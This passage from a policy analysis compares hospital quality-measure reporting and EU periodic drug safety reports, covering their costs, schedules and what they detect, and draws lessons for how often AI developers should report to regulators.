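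In 2017 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began an effort called Meaningful Measures to reduce the number. Its grounds for removing a measure include the following:

- Nearly all hospitals score so well that the measure no longer distinguishes between them.
- A better score does not lead to better results for patients.
- Another measure is more closely linked to those results.
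- The measure has harmful side effects.
- It costs more than it is worth.

CMS added the last of these in 2018. That year it also decided to drop 18 measures from its hospital programmes and to remove another 25 from programmes that duplicated one another. It predicted that this would save hospitals about 2 million hours. That averages about 490 hours for each of the country's roughly 4,100 acute care hospitals, which is a quarter of a full-time job and less than half a percent of the hours Johns Hopkins spent on reporting in 2018.

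The saving was small partly because a hospital that no longer has to report a measure to one programme must still collect the data if another programme requires it. Official estimates can also miss some of the work. Medical Xpress (2017) points out that the official cost of a claims-based measure may fall on the government, which calculates the measure from the bills, but that costs can arise at several levels and should all be counted. At Johns Hopkins, claims-based metrics were the most expensive kind.

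CMS has also continued to add measures. It would be better to ask whether a measure is worth its cost before anyone has to report it. Medical Xpress describes a proposal to make cost estimates a routine part of designing measures, since even rough estimates could help officials choose between measures. The American College of Surgeons has proposed more than 130 standards for operations but chose only six to put into practice, and surgeons will report on four of those. *American College of Surgeons Operative Standards and Breast Cancer Outcomes* argues that hospitals should take on more reporting only if there is strong evidence that it improves patients' results. That rule is stricter than the Paperwork Reduction Act's, which doesn't require evidence that anyone will benefit.

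### What AI regulators can learn from hospitals

An electronic metric cost about a twentieth as much as one based on bills, so designing a question that software can answer may save more time than halving the number of reports. A developer could, for example, use its code-approval system to count the share of training changes that a human expert reviewed, whereas the experts themselves would have to write an essay on the quality of its oversight.

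Reusing existing material does not always save much time. Charnock and colleagues hope later reports will take little staff time, partly because developers already have evaluation results and system cards. Johns Hopkins already had the billing data, but its staff still spent hundreds of hours a year on each metric because small details could change the score. An AI company would have the same reason to work on how a number was recorded if its reputation or permission to release a model depended on that number. Standard definitions would help, as would asking for the raw counts behind a score.

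The two medical studies also suggest that whether reporting takes time from safety work depends on who records the information. At Johns Hopkins, specialists seem to have done most of the work, whereas in doctors' practices the people treating patients did it. AI researchers who had to fill in extra fields for a regulator after every experiment would be in much the same position as the doctors. It would be better for the company to log the information automatically and have a separate team prepare it.

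Questions for AI developers could accumulate as hospital measures have, especially since several states and the EU can each add their own. Regulators could give each question an expiry date, as the Paperwork Reduction Act does. But they should be careful about applying the rule that a measure is no longer useful once everyone does well on it. If every developer reports that its model weights are secure, nobody can use the answers to compare companies, but officials would still want to know as soon as any developer's answer changed.

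Developers could also respond to public scores by choosing tests that their models are likely to pass, much as some surgeons turned away patients. Adjusting scores for difficulty would be even harder than in surgery, because there is no agreed measure of how hard a safety test is.

Measuring the benefits will be much harder in AI than in medicine. Dranove and colleagues could measure whether patients survived and compare two states with the rest of the country. AI reporting laws apply to only a few companies, most of which face similar rules, and the catastrophes the laws are meant to prevent are too rare to count. Researchers would have to use less direct evidence, such as how quickly companies discover incidents and how often a report leads them to change a safeguard.

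Even the staff hours would be harder to classify at an AI company. Saraswathula and colleagues could separate reporting from improving care, but reporting and safety work can overlap when a company has to explain why it thinks a model is safe. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting their report and working with its reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how a model could cause harm. That work also supported changes to training intended to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Counting all those hours as paperwork would overstate how much safety work the report had displaced.

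## Drug safety reports, whose frequency depends on risk

Hospital reporting grew partly because measures were easier to add than to remove. The European Union's medicine regulators, by contrast, can reduce reporting by setting a separate interval for each drug and lengthening it as they learn more about the drug's risks.

A company that sells a medicine in the EU must send regulators periodic safety update reports, which reassess whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks. A report may be due every six months for a new drug but only once a decade for an old, familiar one.

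### What the reports contain and who assesses them

The company estimates how many patients have taken the medicine, summarises new studies, and describes any restriction or withdrawal that a country has imposed for safety reasons. It also explains which signals, or hints of a possible new side effect, it has confirmed, ruled out or left open. Finally, according to the European Medicines Agency's guidance *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, the company must conclude whether the information for doctors and patients needs to change.

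Each report covers data up to a cut-off date. The company must submit it within 70 days of that date, or 90 days if it covers more than a year. A member of EMA's drug safety committee, or one country's regulator, then writes a preliminary assessment within 60 days. The company and the other committee members can comment until day 90, and by day 120 the committee recommends keeping the medicine's licence as it is, changing it, suspending it or revoking it. Any recommendation to act goes to a second body, which takes a position by day 134, and the European Commission may need another 67 days to make the decision binding.

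For a report covering up to a year, these stages can take 271 days, even if the assessment begins on the day the report is due. A side effect that first appears just after a cut-off is not covered until the next report, so with six-monthly reports a binding decision could come about 15 months after the side effect appears.

Urgent news therefore goes through other channels. According to EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), periodic reports are generally not meant for it. Submitting one does not release a company from reporting important new safety information, according to *PSURs (Periodic safety update reports)* by the Italian regulator, AIFA. Suspected side effects also go individually into EudraVigilance, an EU database. These incident reports can reach regulators between periodic reports, but each describes one patient, who might have fallen ill anyway. The periodic report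 compares the number of cases with the number of people who have taken the drug. Ten cases of liver failure are alarming if 10,000 people have taken it, but may be a coincidence if ten million have.

### How regulators set the interval

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) sets the default schedule. Companies must report at least every six months until a medicine goes on sale and for two years afterwards, then once a year for two years, and then every three years. EMA still treats this as the standard cycle.

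Since October 2012, however, EMA has published a list that sets the interval for each active substance (the ingredient that produces a medicine's effect) or combination of substances. This interval overrides the default, according to EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019). The list leaves out substances that only one country has authorised. EMA usually updates it every month, and companies must follow changes starting six months after publication. Regulators can also demand an extra report at any time.

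Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports*, set out the criteria for how often reports are due. Regulators consider whether there is new information about a drug's risks or benefits, and whether it has little safety data so far. They also consider whether the drug has gained a new use that exposes more patients, whether children or pregnant women are likely to take it without its having been properly studied in them, and whether people might misuse it. Companies can request a different interval only for reasons of public health, to avoid duplicate assessments or to match schedules in other countries, so they can't request one because they are short of staff.

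Suppose several EU countries authorised a heart drug on January 1, 2013, that it went on sale the same day, and that regulators kept to the default schedule.

| Period | Interval | Cut-off dates | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | Six months | July 1, 2013; January 1 and July 1, 2014; January 1, 2015 | 4 |
| Next two years | One year | January 1, 2016; January 1, 2017 | 2 |
| Next six years | Three years | January 1, 2020; January 1, 2023 | 2 |

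The company would have written eight reports in ten years, compared with 20 under a fixed six-month interval. If reports of individual cases in early 2018 had suggested that the drug could damage the liver, regulators could have announced a one-year reporting interval on March 1, to take effect on September 1. The next cut-off would then have been January 1, 2019, with the report due by April 1 because it would have covered two years. Under the default schedule, the report would not have been due until March 31, 2020. If April 2019 was still too late, regulators could have demanded a report immediately.

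### Exemptions and joint assessments

Once a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic versions, which contain the same active substance. Makers of generics normally don't have to file periodic reports, and neither do makers of traditional herbal medicines or of medicines that rely on a substance's well-established use. The list shows the substances for which regulators want reports from these companies anyway, perhaps because the data raise a concern or because nobody else is reporting on the substance. If one original manufacturer and 19 generic manufacturers sell the same drug, the exemption can reduce 20 similar reports to one.

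When several companies must report on the same substance, regulators assess their reports together. The companies use the same cut-off date, and the outcome, including the wording of any new warning, binds all of them. EMA began these joint assessments in April 2013 and extended them in January 2015 to substances that only national regulators had authorised. Pooling the data should make a rare side effect easier to notice. Companies also see some of each other's data, because EMA shares the assessment report with them unredacted and does not consider the data commercially confidential.

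### What the reports detect

*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examined 70 reports that companies submitted between July 2008 and June 2010 on medicines made with biotechnology, such as antibodies and hormones. Assessments of 37 percent of the reports called for a change in the official product information, and 83 percent of the reports involved a possible safety concern to follow up. But apart from two products that regulators had already suspended, no assessment concluded that the balance of benefits and risks had changed.

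Ebbers and colleagues followed 106 new concerns into the next report, by which time only seven had led to a change in the product information. About half of the 106 concerns needed more follow-up, and 29 percent needed none. Regulators rarely declared a concern closed, and the number under close monitoring reached 34 in one report.

The results also varied with the age of the medicine:

| Time since first authorisation | Reports | Reports that led to a change in product information |
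|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 5 to 10 years | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| More than 10 years | 20 | 3 (15%) |

The low rate after ten years supports long intervals for old medicines. The default schedule, however, moves to three-year intervals after four years on the market, just before the period when reports most often led to a change. Reports covering six months or less led to a change nearly as often (31 percent) as those covering more than a year (35 percent), so frequent reporting may have produced more changes per year. But regulators tend to want frequent reports on the drugs that worry them most, and 70 reports are too few to separate the effect of frequent reporting from the effect of which drugs were chosen for it.

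It is harder to tell how often regulators learned something new from a report. In an earlier study, Ebbers and colleagues found that periodic reports contributed to 38 percent of regulatory actions on a sample of biotechnology medicines. They also cite Alvarez and colleagues, who traced 64 percent of a selection of safety signals to a periodic report. By that count, about a third of the signals first appeared elsewhere.

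Neither figure shows what would have happened without the reports. The duty covered all products, so there was no comparison group like the one Dranove and colleagues had for heart surgery. A company might also have found a problem through routine monitoring and merely recorded it in the report, in which case the monitoring deserves most of the credit.

### Cost, duplication and reform

The median report in the study was 396 pages long, and the longest was 30,901. Without the appendices, which included lists of individual cases, the median was 69 pages. Despite their length, the reports for 66 percent of the products needed errors corrected, missing data supplied or risks presented differently. Ebbers and colleagues say that companies and regulators spend significant resources on the reports, but do not estimate the hours.

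EU legislation in 2010 removed some of the duplication. Companies would send details of individual side effects only to EudraVigilance, and use the periodic report to explain what the evidence meant for the balance of benefits and risks. The same legislation introduced the exemption for generics. These changes mainly reduced documentation and left the assessment of risk in place.

Some of the remaining work is clerical. For example, if a joint assessment changes the product information, companies sometimes have five days to provide translations into all the other EU languages. Translators can do most of this without taking much time from drug safety scientists.

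Regulators gave 1,880 of the 3,349 entries originally on the new list a 13-year interval that ended in 2025. Most were old medicines without pressing safety issues. By February 2022, 1,188 entries still had the 2025 date, and regulators could not have assessed them all in one year. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues, most of them at EMA, therefore built a statistical tool to propose new intervals.

They first asked officials from 16 national regulators which data mattered and what interval they would choose for 45 substances. Then they fitted an equation to the answers. In simplified form, it was

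ln(1 + T) = a + b ln(1 + A) − c ln(1 + S) + other terms.

Here T is the interval in years, A is the years since first authorisation, and S is the number of signals in the past three years that required regulatory action. The coefficients b and c are positive, so age lengthens the interval and recent signals shorten it. The other terms count formal safety reviews, reports of side effects and reports involving pregnancy, all of which shorten the interval slightly. Only A and S had a statistically significant effect. The equation explained up to 70 percent of the variation in the officials' answers.

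Officials from 16 countries then reviewed the tool's proposals for another 118 entries. All of them agreed with the proposals for 79 entries, and at least 14 agreed with each of the rest. This shows that the tool reproduces regulators' judgement quite well. The study did not test whether the intervals are short enough to catch harmful side effects in time.

The tool's proposed interval was 9 to 10 years for 77 percent of the 1,132 postponed substances it covered. If all 1,132 were assessed every 9.5 years, they would add about 119 assessments a year to the usual 868. Assessing them every three years would add 377. Regulators decided to plan for about 1,000 assessments a year, which should let them review every postponed substance by 2038. Without an increase, some would still be unreviewed in 2100. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues expect little effect on patients, because other safety monitoring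 continues between reports.

Later reforms have not clearly reduced the work. A 2025 amendment, fully applicable since February 12, 2026, was supposed to ease the administrative burden, but many companies find that it has made the rules more complex, according to the law firm Sidley's guide *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules* (2025). Periodic reports must now include updates on how companies are carrying out measures to reduce risk, according to Mondaq's *Updates to the EU Pharmacovigilance Rules*. These updates require some extra writing, but they cover measures that directly affect patients.

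The EU published a much larger reform of its medicines law on December 3, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*. The Commission's original proposal would have left safety reporting mostly unchanged but relaxed some duties for generics and biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines), according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting*.

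### What an equivalent for AI would need

Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues suggest that their tool could help other institutions that periodically assess safety data. An AI regulator would first need a measure of risk. Age was one of the two main factors for medicines, but it would be much less useful for AI models because developers replace their leading models within months. Better measures might be how close a model comes to a dangerous level of ability, how much work it does without human review, and how many serious incidents it has recently caused. In the interval model used earlier for Anthropic's evaluations, these measures would help estimate how often risks change and how much harm a delay would do.

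Officials would have only a few companies to supervise, so they could judge each case themselves and would not need a statistical tool. They might ask for quarterly reports on models that do AI research with little supervision, and yearly reports on older models with few tools.

Officials would also need the power to set those reporting intervals. The EU Code uses a single six-month interval, apart from updates triggered by changes, and California leaves the schedule to developers. New York comes closest to the system for medicines, because the state must agree to any departure from quarterly summaries, but its law does not clearly let officials shorten the interval when a risk grows. Drug companies get six months' notice of a change to their reporting interval, which would be far too long for AI.

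Drug regulators can also suspend or revoke a licence based on these reports. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but the American state laws rely mainly on fines.

The speed of AI development is a more basic problem. An EU drug report can take 271 days from cut-off to binding decision. In that time, a developer that releases a new leading model every three months could replace it about three times. Setting an interval for a company, or for a continuing activity such as automated AI research, would make more sense than setting one for a single model. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the states' internal-use summaries can already cover several models.

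A company's good record would still be weaker evidence than a medicine's. If millions of patients have safely taken a drug for ten years, doctors can reasonably expect similar results in the eleventh, because the active substance is the same. But ten uneventful reports on earlier AI models may be weak evidence that a much more capable successor is safe. The exemption for generics is hard to copy for the same reason. The EU Code excuses some models that are about as safe as a reference model, but two models with similar test scores can behave differently on new tasks.

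Joint assessment may be the easiest part to adapt. California, New York, Illinois and the EU could appoint one regulator to lead the review of a company's report and share its findings with the others, so the company's specialists wouldn't have to answer the same questions four times. Comparing several developers' reports on the same risk could also be valuable, but developers would probably resist revealing as much to rivals as drug companies do.

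The schedule would also have to start earlier. Periodic reports on a medicine begin only after it has been through trials on a limited number of patients and regulators have authorised it. But AI developers can give an unreleased model access to their own code and computing systems without a regulator's permission. A model might therefore be most dangerous before release, when its abilities are least understood and its safeguards are unfinished. An AI regulator might want the most frequent reports during internal use and less frequent ones after the model has been on the market for a while.
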